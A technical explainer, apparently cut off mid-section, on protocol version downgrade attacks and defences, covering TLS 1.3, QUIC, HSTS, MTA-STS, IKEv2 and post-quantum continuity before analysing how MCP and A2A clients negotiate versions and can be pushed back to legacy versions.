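In TLS 1.3, the server asks for a second hello message if the client's Diffie-Hellman value is for a group the server does not want. In Draft 10, the transcript restarted at that point, so the signature did not cover the first hello. Bhargavan and colleagues showed that an attacker could use this to change the group with some servers. Since Draft 11, the transcript has continued across the retry.

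### The marker in the server's random value

These protections apply only if the server chooses TLS 1.3. An attacker can delete the `supported_versions` extension from the client's hello, which forces the server to treat the client as supporting TLS 1.2 at most. The server then follows the rules of TLS 1.2, where the signature covers no version list. Without a further measure, a client and server that both support TLS 1.3 would still be vulnerable to every downgrade attack that worked against TLS 1.2.

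The repair uses a field that TLS 1.2 already signs. In both versions the server's hello contains a 32-byte random value. A TLS 1.3 server that picks TLS 1.2 must replace the last eight bytes with

44 4F 57 4E 47 52 44 01

which are the character codes for "DOWNGRD" followed by the number 1. If it picks anything older, the last byte is 00. A TLS 1.3 client that receives an answer in an older version must look for these bytes. If it finds them, the server supports TLS 1.3 as well, so the two should have agreed on it, and the client ends the connection. A server that really is limited to TLS 1.2 sends ordinary random bytes, which match one of the two markers by accident about once in 2⁶³ connections.

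In a TLS 1.2 Diffie-Hellman exchange, the server's signature covers the random values of both sides, so an attacker who overwrites the marker invalidates the signature. Clients that don't recognize the marker treat it as random bytes and keep working. Bhargavan and colleagues developed the idea with the TLS working group. In their original design, the server wrote the highest protocol version it supported into the random value.

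The marker has no such protection in static RSA, the older key exchange in which the client encrypts a secret with the key from the server's certificate. The server signs nothing in that exchange, so only the finished messages protect the random value, and their key comes from the encrypted secret. An attacker who can decrypt the secret during the handshake, as the fast version of DROWN allowed, can replace the marker and forge the finished messages. TLS 1.3 has no static RSA, but Rescorla notes that the marker does not protect a TLS 1.2 connection from downgrade if the connection uses static RSA. An operator who must keep TLS 1.2 can close this gap by turning static RSA off.

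### What counts as a downgrade, formally

Two ends can agree perfectly on a version and still be the victims of a downgrade, so a definition has to compare the outcome with something other than the two ends' views of it. Bhargavan and colleagues compare it with what the two configurations would have produced undisturbed. Let cfg_C and cfg_S be the configurations of the client and the server, and let Nego(cfg_C, cfg_S) be the mode (the version, algorithms and identities) on which they settle when nobody interferes. A client's completed session is downgraded if

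mode ≠ Nego(cfg_C, cfg_S)

The server's configuration means the configuration of the client's partner, which is the server session with the same unique identifier. In TLS, this identifier can be the pair of random values from the hello messages. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing a downgrade.

A client might enable versions 1.3 and 1.2, and a server 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, with a rule that they always choose the newest version they share. Nego then gives 1.3. If the session completes with 1.2, it has been downgraded, even though both ends enabled 1.2, both report using it, and there may be no known attack on it. If the server had not enabled 1.3, Nego would give 1.2, and the same outcome would be correct. If the client ended up with 1.1, which it never enabled, the protocol would fail a more basic requirement that Bhargavan and colleagues call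 negotiation correctness. FREAK was a failure of that kind, because clients accepted a type of key they had not offered to use.

Neither end can identify a downgrade from its own list alone. Either the client needs authentic information about what the server supports, or the server needs an authentic copy of the client's offer. The TLS 1.3 signature confirms the client's full offer. The marker shows only that the server supports 1.3, but that is enough to detect this particular downgrade.

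The definition also includes a condition, DP, that specifies which pairs of configurations a protocol guarantees to protect. For SSH, DP depends only on one side's configuration. That side is protected if it requires authentication, accepts only honest keys and allows only strong signature algorithms, whatever else its peer supports. For TLS 1.2, DP must also restrict the server's configuration, because a server that supports weak groups can expose even a strictly configured client.

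For TLS 1.3 with the marker, Bhargavan and colleagues proved that an attacker's chance of forcing an older version on a client is at most

n² / 2^(r+1) + (chance of a hash collision) + (chance of a forged signature)

where n is the number of sessions and r is the number of random bits in the server's value. The marker leaves 24 random bytes, so r is 192. After a trillion sessions, which is about 2⁴⁰, the first term is about 2⁻¹¹³. The security therefore depends on the hash function and the signature. The proof assumes that the client allows only Diffie-Hellman key exchanges and that no RSA key serves for both signing and encryption. Under slightly stricter conditions, a client that supports a range of versions up to 1.3 is as safe from downgrade as one that supports 1.3 alone, provided that both ends implement the countermeasures.

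Such a proof covers only the choices that Nego includes. Bhargavan and colleagues also proved SSH downgrade secure, seven years before Terrapin, but their proof concerns what the two sides settle in the handshake, and Terrapin deleted a message sent afterwards. The proofs do not protect two parties who both accept a completely broken mode, since an attacker can then forge whatever check the mode contains.

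### QUIC: checking the list afterwards

QUIC, the transport protocol beneath HTTP/3, uses TLS 1.3 for its handshake. A client has to choose a QUIC version before it hears from the server. If the server can't use that version, it replies with a Version Negotiation packet that lists the ones it offers. The client and server share no keys yet, so anyone on the network path can forge this packet. QUIC version 1 therefore gave clients no safe way to act on it.

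In *Compatible Version Negotiation for QUIC*, Schinazi and Rescorla let the client act on the packet and check it later. The server sends its list of versions again during the new connection's handshake, which authenticates it. The client works out which version it would have chosen from this list and closes the connection if that version differs from the one in use. This check almost directly tests the formal definition.

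In one example, a client supports versions 10, 12 and 14 and prefers higher numbers, but opens with 12. The server supports 10, 13 and 14.

| | Undisturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in the unprotected packet | 10, 13, 14 | 10, 13 (forged) |
| Client reconnects with | 14 | 10 |
| Authenticated list from the server | 13, 14 | 10, 13, 14 |
| Client would have chosen | 14 | 14 |
| Result | Connection continues | Client closes the connection |

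The authenticated list is shorter in the undisturbed case because that server's operator has not deployed version 10 on every machine. The client must also ignore any Version Negotiation packet that lists the version the client first used, since a server that supports that version does not need to send one.

If the client has reacted to a Version Negotiation packet and the server then sends no authenticated list of versions, the client must close the connection. This rule avoids the old error of treating a missing response as a sign that a feature is unsupported. The one exception is for servers that predate the mechanism. A client that has reconnected with version 1 treats a missing list as a list containing only version 1. An attacker can't exploit this exception by deleting the list, because version 1 authenticates the part of the handshake that carries it.

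Large services run many servers and can't update them all at once. A client might receive a packet from an updated server and then reconnect to one that still runs old software, which would look like an attack. To avoid false alarms, operators first make every server accept the new version, then make every server offer it, and only then add it to the authenticated list, waiting about a minute between steps. Until the last step, a downgrade can go undetected. If the servers already offer version 14 but the authenticated list is still "10, 13", an attacker can forge a packet with "10, 13", and the client's check will confirm version 10.

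QUIC also has a faster method, in which the server switches to a similar version without making the client reconnect. Schinazi and Rescorla warn that negotiation between such versions is only as secure as the weakest version that both sides support. If an attacker can break an old version's handshake, that handshake no longer protects the list of versions sent in it.

### HSTS and MTA-STS: remembering what the other side supports

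No handshake check can stop the stripping attacks on web and mail traffic, because the attacker prevents the handshake from starting. The client has to know beforehand that the other side supports encryption. With HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a website tells the browser over an https connection to use only https for a certain time:

```
Strict-Transport-Security: max-age=31536000
```

The number is one year in seconds. During that time, the browser changes any http address for that site to https before sending anything, so sslstrip has no unencrypted request to intercept. The browser also stops letting the user bypass certificate errors on that site.

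MTA-STS does the same for mail delivery. A domain announces in the Domain Name System (DNS) that it has a policy, and publishes the policy on a web server at a fixed https address. For the domain shop.example it might read:

```
version: STSv1
mode: enforce
mx: mail.shop.example
max_age: 604800
```

A sending mail server that supports MTA-STS fetches this file and keeps it for a week. During that time it delivers mail for the domain only to the named server, and only over TLS with a valid certificate. If an attacker deletes the STARTTLS line, the sender holds the message back instead of sending it in plaintext.

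Both methods are weak at first contact. A browser that has never visited a site has no policy for it, so an attacker who intercepts the first http request can keep the browser on http and remove the header that would have created one. With MTA-STS, an attacker can block the DNS announcement, and a sender with no stored policy will act as if the domain has none. The weakness returns whenever a policy expires. For HSTS, browser makers reduce it by shipping a list of sites that require https, which protects first visits to those sites only.

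A remembered policy also binds the operator. A site that has set a one-year https policy cannot simply go back to http, because browsers that have stored the policy will refuse to connect.

### Removing old versions

All of these repairs leave the old version available and try to prevent its misuse. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standards, has also removed old versions. Its document RFC 8996 deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021, after earlier documents had done the same for SSL 2.0 and 3.0. Rescorla's 2026 revision puts the ban into the TLS 1.3 standard. Software must not negotiate any of the four versions "for any reason", or offer RC4 or any cipher with a strength below 112 bits.

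RFC 8996 also made the specification of TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV obsolete. With the older versions gone, the only remaining downgrade is from TLS 1.3 to 1.2, and the TLS 1.3 downgrade marker lets the client detect it when the connection uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange.

Removing a weak option protects against more than a negotiation check can. It stops a downgrade even if the other end is careless, and it would have stopped DROWN, in which the victim's own negotiation was sound, if the operator had removed SSL 2.0 from every server with the same key. But a standard can only forbid an option, and operators still have to disable it. About a quarter of web servers still supported export suites when Bhargavan and colleagues wrote in January 2016, although those suites had been deprecated since 2000. Rescorla's revision still specifies the marker that ends in 00, for servers that negotiate TLS 1.1 or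 older despite the ban.

### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and the elliptic-curve methods in common use. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist such a computer, but clients and servers will support both kinds for years, so an attacker could try to make them negotiate the weaker kind.

One IETF project concerns IKEv2, the protocol that sets up keys for many virtual private networks. Bhargavan and colleagues had already reported in 2016 that IKEv2 does not prevent downgrades. In standard IKEv2 each side signs its own opening message, but not the one it received. Smyslov and Patton (2025), in *Downgrade Prevention in IKEv2*, list what an attacker needs:

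- a position on the path, with the ability to change messages
- two peers that both allow a strong and a weak key exchange, and the ability to break the weak one in real time
- the long-term authentication key of one peer, or the ability to break that peer's authentication in real time

An attacker who has the initiator's long-term key can delete the strong methods from the initiator's offer and forge the signature that the responder expects over the altered message. The responder's signature on its own reply is genuine, so the initiator doesn't notice the attack.

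*Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* uses the same remedy as TLS 1.3. In its July 2026 version, both peers authenticate the full transcript of the opening exchange. The responder's signature covers the offer as it arrived, so the initiator can see whether it was changed. An attacker would have to defeat the authentication of both peers. The protection works only if both implement the extension. By August 2026, the document had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a standard.

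A signed transcript does not help if the attacker can forge the signature. During the transition to post-quantum cryptography, a TLS server may hold both a post-quantum certificate and a traditional one, and clients will have to accept traditional certificates from servers that have no other kind. An attacker with a secret quantum computer could forge a traditional signature to impersonate the server, and the client would assume the server had not upgraded. No proof covers this case, in which both sides accept a broken mode.

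Sheffer and Reddy (2026), in *PQC Continuity*, propose to handle it with a remembered policy modelled on HSTS. The proposal is an individual draft, not an IETF standard:

1. The client indicates in its hello message that it supports the extension.
2. The server presents a post-quantum certificate and states, in seconds, how long it will continue to do so.
3. The client completes the handshake and stores the commitment with the server's name and port.
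4. Until the commitment expires, the client requires post-quantum certificates along the whole chain from that server, and ends the handshake if it receives a traditional one.

A server can withdraw the commitment early by sending a period of zero. An attacker who can forge only traditional certificates can't do this, because the client would reject the forged certificate first. But a client that doesn't reconnect never receives the zero and will enforce the old commitment until it runs out, so Sheffer and Reddy advise operators to start with periods of about a day.

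The first connection is unprotected, as with HSTS. An attacker who controls it can stop the client from storing a commitment, though the client will learn of the server's support the next time it connects directly. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sheffer and Reddy called the scheme "a mitigation, not a complete fix".

Inspection proxies, which many companies run, complicate the scheme further because they end the client's TLS connection and present their own certificates. Sheffer and Reddy forbid such a proxy from making a commitment on the server's behalf unless it can present post-quantum certificates to the client for as long as the commitment lasts. A laptop that stores a server's commitment at home might also receive a traditional certificate from the proxy at work. The draft lets clients decide whether to accept a traditional certificate from a proxy their organisation has configured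 them to trust.

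## How an MCP client chooses a version, and where it can be pushed back

Unlike TLS 1.3 and QUIC, MCP's own messages give a client no way to check that nobody interfered with the negotiation. A dual-era client sends a modern request first and decides from the reply whether the server is modern or legacy. It treats several kinds of failure as signs of a legacy server, so anyone who can cause one of those failures can move the client back to an older version.

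### The legacy handshake

A legacy client first sends an `initialize` request with the protocol version it is requesting, its capabilities and its name. The server replies with the same version if it supports it, and otherwise with another version, normally the newest it has. If the client doesn't support that version, it disconnects. This exchange sets the version for the whole session. Over HTTP, the server can also issue a session ID that the client must repeat in every later request, as Model Context Protocol shows in its announcement of the 2026 release candidate.

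If the client and server both still support version 2025-03-26, an attacker can change the client's offer to that version, and the client will treat the server's reply as an ordinary counter-offer. As in SSL 2.0, nothing later in the handshake confirms what the client originally offered.

Some clients are stricter about counter-offers than others. The C# SDK (software development kit, the library developers use to build clients and servers) used to reject any version other than the one a developer had set. mikekistler treated this as a bug and proposed that the client accept any version it supports. According to Model Context Protocol's *Class McpClientOptions*, which documents the SDK's current settings, a client with a set version again rejects any other.

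### A version in every request

A modern server checks the version in each request and accepts or rejects that request independently, according to the versioning page of Model Context Protocol. In this example, a client asks for a server's details using 2027-06-01, an invented later version:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: server/discover
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2027-06-01

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
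  "id": 21,
  "method": "server/discover",
  "params": { "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2027-06-01"
  } }
}
```

The server's newest version is 2026-07-28, so it replies with an error:

```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "error": {
    "code": -32022,
    "message": "Unsupported protocol version",
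    "data": {
      "requested": "2027-06-01",
      "supported": ["2026-07-28", "2025-11-25"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client should now pick a version from `supported` that it also supports and resend the request. If there is none, it should show the user an error. A client that starts with an ordinary tool call handles error -32022 the same way.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request, with error -32020, if the version in the header differs from the one in the body. The headers let gateways and load balancers route a request without reading its body, but Model Context Protocol treats the body as authoritative. Without the check, a gateway could act on one version or tool name and the server on another. An attacker who can edit the whole request can still pass the check by changing both values.

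An attacker might also strip the header. Clients from before 2025-06-18 never sent one, so a server that still supports them may treat a request without the header as version 2025-03-26. The Ruby SDK's server does this. Under a June 2026 change to its code (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it will reject such requests only once it stops supporting 2025-03-26. A modern request also has its version in the body, so stripping the header should work only against a server that does not check the body.

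A malicious client could also use an old version number to get past a gateway that applies security rules to the headers. For example, a gateway might block a dangerous tool by checking the `Mcp-Name` header. Only the modern rules require the server to compare that header with the body, so the client could declare an older version, put a permitted name in the header and call the blocked tool in the body. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, these gateways should reject any request whose version is missing or too old to require the comparison.

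### The list of supported versions is unsigned

An MCP client can't verify that the server wrote the version list in error -32022, because the error has no signature or MAC. Neither does the list in a successful reply to `server/discover`. An attacker who can edit the reply above could delete "2026-07-28" and leave "2025-11-25". A QUIC client can't verify the first list it receives either, but it later gets an authenticated copy in the handshake. An MCP client can only ask again, and the attacker can edit the second reply too.

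The rules don't fully settle what a client should do if the list contains only legacy versions. The client is supposed to choose from the list and not fall back to `initialize`, but a legacy version can only begin with `initialize`. The C# client does fall back, to a legacy version that the server advertises. *Add draft protocol support* (halter73, 2026), a draft of the code change that brought the new revision to the C# SDK, reports a test against a server built with the Go SDK. The server returned an unsupported-version error, and the client went on to use 2025-11-25 and list the server's ten tools. This was the right result for a server that really was old, but the client would do the same if an attacker had removed the newer versions from the list.

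### Over HTTP, an unrecognised error means "legacy"

A dual-era client that connects to a server over HTTP works through these steps:

1. It sends a modern request. If the server answers it normally, the client stays modern.
2. If the reply has status 400 (bad request), the client reads the body. Errors -32020 and -32022, and -32021 for a missing client capability, come only from modern servers. If the client finds one, it corrects the request or picks another version.
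3. If the body is empty or contains anything else, the client sends `initialize` and uses a legacy version from then on.
4. If the server doesn't support that way of connecting either, the client may try HTTP+SSE, the transport from the 2024-11-05 version. It sends a GET request and waits for a stream of messages that begins with an event named `endpoint`. If that event arrives, the client uses the old transport for everything that follows.

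The rule in step 3 is broad because legacy servers predate the modern errors and return whatever errors their developers chose. In halter73's tests, for example, a Python server rejected the first request over HTTP with the general code -32600. MCP therefore defines how a client recognises a modern server, and the client takes any other error as a sign of a legacy one.

An attacker who can replace the first reply needs only this:

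```
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request
Content-Length: 0
```

The client sends `initialize`, and a dual-era server answers as it would any old client. Every later message can be genuine, as in POODLE. MCP has no equivalent of TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, so the client has no standard way to tell the server that this `initialize` is a retry, and the server has no reason to refuse it. If the attacker let the first request through and replaced only the reply, the server's log will still contain evidence of the downgrade, in the form of a successful modern request followed by `initialize` from the same client.

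During the legacy handshake, the attacker can then edit the offer or counter-offer to push both ends down further, from 2025-11-25 to an older version. Forcing them onto the HTTP+SSE transport is harder because the server must still host its endpoints. MCP deprecated the transport in March 2025, and Microsoft's *Announcing v2.0 of the official MCP C# SDK* (2026) reports that the SDK now disables those endpoints by default.

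A gateway can cause the same fallback unintentionally. If a gateway finds a missing or malformed header, the specification requires it to return an HTTP error status, but doesn't require it to include a JSON-RPC error that the client would recognise as modern. So a gateway that follows the specification can reject a modern request with an empty 400 response, and a dual-era client that also follows it will treat the server as legacy. If the gateway rejects older versions too, as the specification advises for gateways that apply rules to headers, the fallback fails and somebody will probably notice. Otherwise, the client continues on a legacy version.

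Coding errors can also push a client back to an older version. While testing the C# client, halter73 found that it fell back to `initialize` after a header-mismatch error, even though that error identifies a modern server. In another case, the client silently switched to HTTP+SSE after receiving a modern error. The draft fixed both problems.

Preview versions of the SDKs may cause a similar problem. The unsupported-version error was number -32004 until shortly before the release, when it became -32022. If a server running preview code still sends -32004, a client that supports only the final numbers will not recognise the error and will treat the server as legacy.

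### For local servers, silence also means "legacy"

A local server communicates over standard input and output (stdio), so the client has no HTTP status to check. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) recommends that a dual-era client send `server/discover` first. If the server returns its details, or an error that only modern servers use, the client continues with the modern protocol. If the server returns any other error, or doesn't respond within a reasonable time, the client falls back to `initialize`.

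In an earlier draft from Model Context Protocol, the client fell back only when it received error -32601, "method not found". The specification change *docs(spec): consolidate back-compat rule and broaden stdio fallback* broadened this rule because legacy servers don't have to return that code for an unknown request, or reply at all. The final rule forbids clients from tying the fallback to a single error code. The broader rule lets clients connect to more old servers, but it also lets an attacker cause the fallback by discarding one reply.

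An attacker who controls a program wrapped around a local server can already change every message, so they have little need for a downgrade. Accidental downgrades are probably more common. To a client, a modern server that takes too long to load looks the same as a legacy server that doesn't reply.

The SDKs also probe local servers in different ways. Some legacy servers, including those built with the official Rust SDK, exit if they receive anything before `initialize`. The TypeScript client therefore starts a second, short-lived copy of the server and sends `server/discover` to the copy. If the copy exits, the client treats the server as legacy and starts the real one. The client discards the copy's error output, so if a modern server crashes for an unrelated reason, the message explaining the crash is lost. The C# draft instead sends both `server/discover` and `initialize` to the same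 process.

A client that supports only modern versions cannot fall back, but the specification still recommends that it probe first, because some legacy servers never check that `initialize` came before a tool call. Such a server may run a modern client's tool call under legacy rules while the client applies modern ones. With the probe, the client gets a clear failure before it calls any tools.

### A wrong result can last

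A client doesn't have to repeat this for each request. Model Context Protocol treats "modern" or "legacy" as a property of the server and recommends that clients cache the result. For a local server, the result should last as long as the process. For a remote server, it applies to the whole origin (scheme, host name and port). Clients may also keep the result across restarts, and should probe again if the cached assumption fails.

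When a client has wrongly cached a server as "modern", its next request returns an error and it probes again. A wrong "legacy" result causes no error, because the client sends `initialize` and a dual-era server answers it. According to Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK reference, a stale legacy result "succeeds silently forever". One forged 400 could therefore keep a client on a legacy version long after the attacker has lost access to the connection. HSTS also has clients store information about a server, but it records that the server supports the safer option, whereas MCP's cache can record that the server lacks it.

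If one worker process stores a false legacy result in a shared cache, every worker that reads it will use a legacy version. The TypeScript SDK accepts a stored result through a setting named `prior`, and Model Context Protocol's *Gateways and worker fleets* describes how multiple workers can reuse one result and skip the probe. The SDK does not check how old the result is, but its documentation advises applications to store a date with each legacy result and stop using it after a set period.

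Caching can also keep a client on the legacy version during an ordinary upgrade. Suppose an operator runs ten servers behind a load balancer and has upgraded nine of them. If the client's first request reaches the old one, the client marks the whole origin as legacy, and the nine upgraded servers will keep answering its legacy requests. Two unrelated MCP servers at different paths on the same host also share an origin, so a client that follows the rule literally could apply the older server's result to both.

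Nothing in a legacy session corrects the mistake. According to the specification, legacy clients have "no fall-forward mechanism", so they cannot move to a modern version even if the server lists one. A modern-only server should therefore include its supported versions in the error it returns to `initialize`, since the user may see no other explanation. A dual-era server completes the handshake instead of returning an error, and MCP defines no marker like the one in TLS 1.3 to signal to a dual-era client that they should have agreed on a newer version.

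### How the SDKs treat each reply

The specification does not define what a client should conclude from some replies, such as a server's demand for a login before it answers the first request. The table compares the TypeScript SDK in `auto` mode, where it probes first, with the C# SDK under its default settings.

| Reply to the first modern request | TypeScript, `auto` mode | C#, default settings |
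|---|---|---|
| 400 with an unrecognised body | Falls back to `initialize` | Falls back to `initialize` |
| 401 or 403 (login required or access refused) | Starts the login process or reports an error, with no fallback | Options page gives no rule |
| 5xx (server failure) | Reports an error, with no fallback | Options page gives no rule |
| No reply before the timeout | Reports an error over HTTP, falls back for a local server | Falls back, after 5 seconds unless the developer changes the limit |
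| Browser blocks the request under its cross-origin rules | Falls back to `initialize` | Options page gives no rule |

Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* gives the TypeScript rules, which separate evidence about the protocol from ordinary network trouble. A 403 never causes a fallback, even if the gateway that sent it would have accepted `initialize`. The client also reports an error if the connection closes during the probe over HTTP, or if the server returns a success status with an unusable body.

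The browser rule is an exception for compatibility. Before a web page can call a server on another site, the browser checks which headers that server accepts, using a system called CORS (cross-origin resource sharing). Many legacy servers have a fixed list that doesn't include the new MCP headers, so the browser blocks the modern request before the server can process it. The TypeScript client falls back in that case because it couldn't otherwise reach those servers.

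For C#, the first row relies on halter73's June draft, in which the client sent `initialize` after an empty body, an unreadable one or any unrecognised JSON-RPC error. Developers had to opt in to the new revision in that draft, but the released SDK, version 2.0, prefers it by default and falls back automatically. The release also lets developers change the probe timeout, which the draft fixed at five seconds. It drops the draft's separate setting for a minimum version and uses `ProtocolVersion` for that as well. The draft did not compare the version header with the body, but according to Microsoft, a server now returns an error if a header and the body disagree.

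By default, the TypeScript client opens with `initialize` without probing first, and the SDK's standard HTTP server accepts this by default. Two programs built on the current SDK can therefore end up on 2025-11-25 even though both support 2026-07-28. This is not a downgrade under the definition of Bhargavan and colleagues, because the two configurations produce that result with no interference, but both programs still lack any protection that exists only in the modern version. The Model Context Protocol guide advises against `auto` for command-line tools that start a new server on each run, since a legacy server that doesn't answer the probe would delay each run by the full timeout.

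The Ruby client, like the C# one, probes and falls back by default, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation. The Model Context Protocol's Python guide describes a similar `auto` mode and says the fallback "only ever fires against a real pre-2026 server". That is true if every reply comes from the server unaltered, which the client itself cannot confirm.

### What the proposal claimed, and what TLS prevents

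A proposal called SEP-2575 removed the handshake. Because there is no longer a session, its security section requires servers to authenticate each request separately. Apart from that, according to Model Context Protocol, the proposal "does not introduce additional security concerns".

This is partly right, because the old `initialize` exchange had no signature or MAC, so removing it removed no protection against downgrades. Legacy clients already accepted counter-offers that an attacker could edit. But the proposal also introduced the fallback from modern to legacy versions. Under its backward compatibility section, a 400 or an unknown-method error should trigger this fallback. That gives attackers a new way to interfere, which the security section doesn't cover.

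The proposal's designers considered keeping the handshake as an option but rejected the idea because clients and servers would need two separate sets of logic, with more room for bugs. Dual-era software has both sets anyway while it supports legacy versions, and the errors halter73 fixed were in the code that chooses between them.

TLS prevents most of the attacks in this section when a single connection runs from the client to the server. An attacker on the network then cannot forge an empty 400 response, shorten the list of supported versions, strip a header or edit the legacy handshake. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can still do all of these.

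TLS does not stop an attacker from delaying or dropping encrypted packets. Over HTTP, the TypeScript client returns an error if it gets no reply, so outside a browser the attacker can only prevent the connection. The C# client instead starts the legacy handshake by sending `initialize` after five seconds without a reply. Its options page does not limit this to local servers, and its examples of slow connections are satellite links and serverless hosts that have to start up. An attacker could therefore delay the reply to `server/discover` for a little over five seconds, then let everything through. The client allows 60 seconds for the whole connection by default, which leaves plenty of time for the legacy handshake. This is an inference from the documentation, not a demonstrated attack.

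Developers can switch off the separate five-second limit, so that only the 60-second limit applies. If the server doesn't respond, the result should then be an error, but the client would also be unable to connect to legacy servers that ignore `server/discover`.

The TypeScript client may have a similar weakness in browsers. For privacy reasons, a browser gives a page's script the same generic error whether CORS blocked the request or the connection broke. An attacker who cuts the connection during the probe might therefore trigger the fallback meant for old servers, unless the SDK can distinguish the two causes in some other way.

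## How A2A agents choose a version, and where they can be pushed back

An A2A client chooses a version from those listed in the agent's Agent Card before it sends its first request. It therefore doesn't have to guess, as an MCP client does when it falls back, but an attacker who can edit the card can influence the choice. An attacker can also interfere later by removing the version header, forging an error or blocking a connection.

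### From the Agent Card to the first request

Suppose a company runs an agent that checks invoices. The agent supports two bindings, A2A's term for the different ways of carrying the same operations. One is JSON-RPC and the other is gRPC, a system for remote calls that uses a compact binary format. The agent supports A2A 1.0 and 0.3 over both, so its card has four entries. Shortened, it might read:

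```
{
  "name": "Invoice checker",
  "version": "5.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://invoices.example:5001",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://invoices.example:5002",
      "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3" },
    { "url": "https://invoices.example/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
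    { "url": "https://invoices.example/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3" }
  ],
  "protocolVersion": "0.3",
  "url": "https://invoices.example/rpc",
  "preferredTransport": "JSONRPC"
}
```

The last three fields are for 0.3 clients, which expect a single protocol version and a main address at the top level of the card. Version 1.0 moved this information into `supportedInterfaces`, so a card that serves both kinds of client must include both forms.

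A client that supports both versions, but only over JSON-RPC, would connect like this:

1. It fetches the card from `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's domain.
2. It reads `supportedInterfaces` from the top and takes the first entry it can use. It skips the two gRPC entries and takes the third, JSON-RPC at 1.0.
3. It sends its request to that entry's address with the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`, and repeats the header on every later request.
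4. The server processes the request under the rules of 1.0. If that interface doesn't support 1.0, the server returns a `VersionNotSupportedError`.

For step 2, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the client to select the first transport it supports, with no instruction to prefer a newer protocol version. Sample code in the A2A Protocol change log takes the first entry whose version the client supports. A client that follows this pattern will use version 0.3 whenever a usable 0.3 entry comes first, even if it also supports 1.0.

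In A2A, unlike in TLS, the server publishes a list of the versions it supports and the client chooses one, without telling the server which other versions the client supports. The server therefore can't distinguish a client that supports only an old version from one that was tricked into choosing it. A2A also has no equivalent of TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, which TLS clients use to mark a retry at a lower version.

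### Which versions connect

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* reports tests of every pairing of old and new software, using versions 0.3.25 and 1.0.0 of the Python SDK.

| | 0.3 server | 1.0 server, default settings | 1.0 server, 0.3 compatibility on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 client | Connects | Fails when it reads the card | Connects |
| 1.0 client | Connects, using 0.3 | Connects, using 1.0 | Connects, using 1.0 |

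By default, a 1.0 Python server refuses 0.3 clients, while a 1.0 Python client accepts 0.3 from any agent whose card offers nothing newer. To let 0.3 clients connect, the server's operator has to make two changes described in A2A Protocol's *A2A Python SDK Migration Guide*: add a 0.3 entry to the card and set `enable_v0_3_compat=True` on the server's routes.

Other SDKs enable 0.3 support differently. According to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0 CR1 released*, a Java server accepts 0.3 clients once a developer adds a compatibility library to the build, with no change to the code, so reviewers have to check the server's dependencies as well as its source. To reach a 0.3 agent from a Java client, a developer has to create a separate `Client_v0_3` object, which makes an unnoticed change of version less likely. In Rust, ADK-Rust's *adk-server 0.8.4* checks versions against a fixed list that contains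 both 0.3 and 1.0.

Many operators still have a reason to turn compatibility on. The JavaScript SDK did not reach a stable 1.0 release until 22 July 2026, according to Ghumare, four months after the specification froze. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents a commercial service that publishes 0.3 cards. MuleSoft, which sells integration software, moved its A2A connector from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August 2026 as a breaking change. Its *A2A Connector Release Notes* still list 1.0.0 as the protocol version for the 2 November release, so 1.0 appears to be the newest version in use.

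### An edited Agent Card

An attacker who can change the card for the invoice agent has three easy ways to make a client choose 0.3:

- delete the two 1.0 entries
- move a 0.3 entry to the top of the list
- delete `supportedInterfaces` entirely

Reordering is the hardest edit to notice, because every entry in the card is still accurate. The third edit is a form of stripping. Under the specification, clients read `supportedInterfaces` "if present", and the three older fields that remain look like they came from a 0.3 agent. A client that can read 0.3 cards, as the Python one can, then has no indication that the agent supports 1.0.

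If the server has 0.3 compatibility enabled, all three edits work against a client that supports both versions, because the client sends valid 0.3 requests to a genuine address and the server answers them. If the server supports only 1.0, its card has no 0.3 entry to move up, and the attacker would have to invent one. The client's first 0.3 request would then fail with a `VersionNotSupportedError`, so the attacker could disrupt the connection but not downgrade it. A client that supports only 1.0 can't be downgraded in either case, because it skips any 0.3 entries and reports an error if it finds nothing else.

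The agent card is an ordinary web document, so TLS protects it between the client and the server that publishes it. A signature would expose edits to the card even if it came through a registry, provided that the client checks the signature.

A client can also keep using a false card after the attack ends. A2A Protocol recommends that clients follow the usual HTTP caching rules, under which the response sets how long to keep the card. An attacker who edits the card in transit can also edit that period, for example setting it to a year with `max-age=31536000`. MCP's cached "legacy" results have the same weakness.

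Caching can keep clients on an older protocol version even without an attacker. When a stored card expires, the client can check whether it has changed by sending the server a label called an ETag, which the server issued with the card. The specification suggests deriving the ETag from the card's `version` field or from a hash of the card. But `version` is the agent's own release number, and it may stay the same when an operator adds 1.0 support. An ETag derived from it would then also stay the same, so the server would report no change and clients would keep the 0.3 card. A hash avoids this because it changes with any edit to the card.

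Copies of the card on other platforms can also become outdated. Google's Gemini Enterprise stores a copy when someone registers an agent, and according to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, the operator has to update that copy after adding support for 1.0.

Some agents have a second, extended Agent Card, which a client can fetch after it logs in. The client should use this card in place of the public one for the rest of the session. Ghumare shows that in the Python SDK, the operator supplies the extended card as a separate object. If the operator adds version 1.0 to the public card but forgets to add it to the extended one, a client could start on 1.0 and switch to 0.3 after logging in.

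### A missing version header

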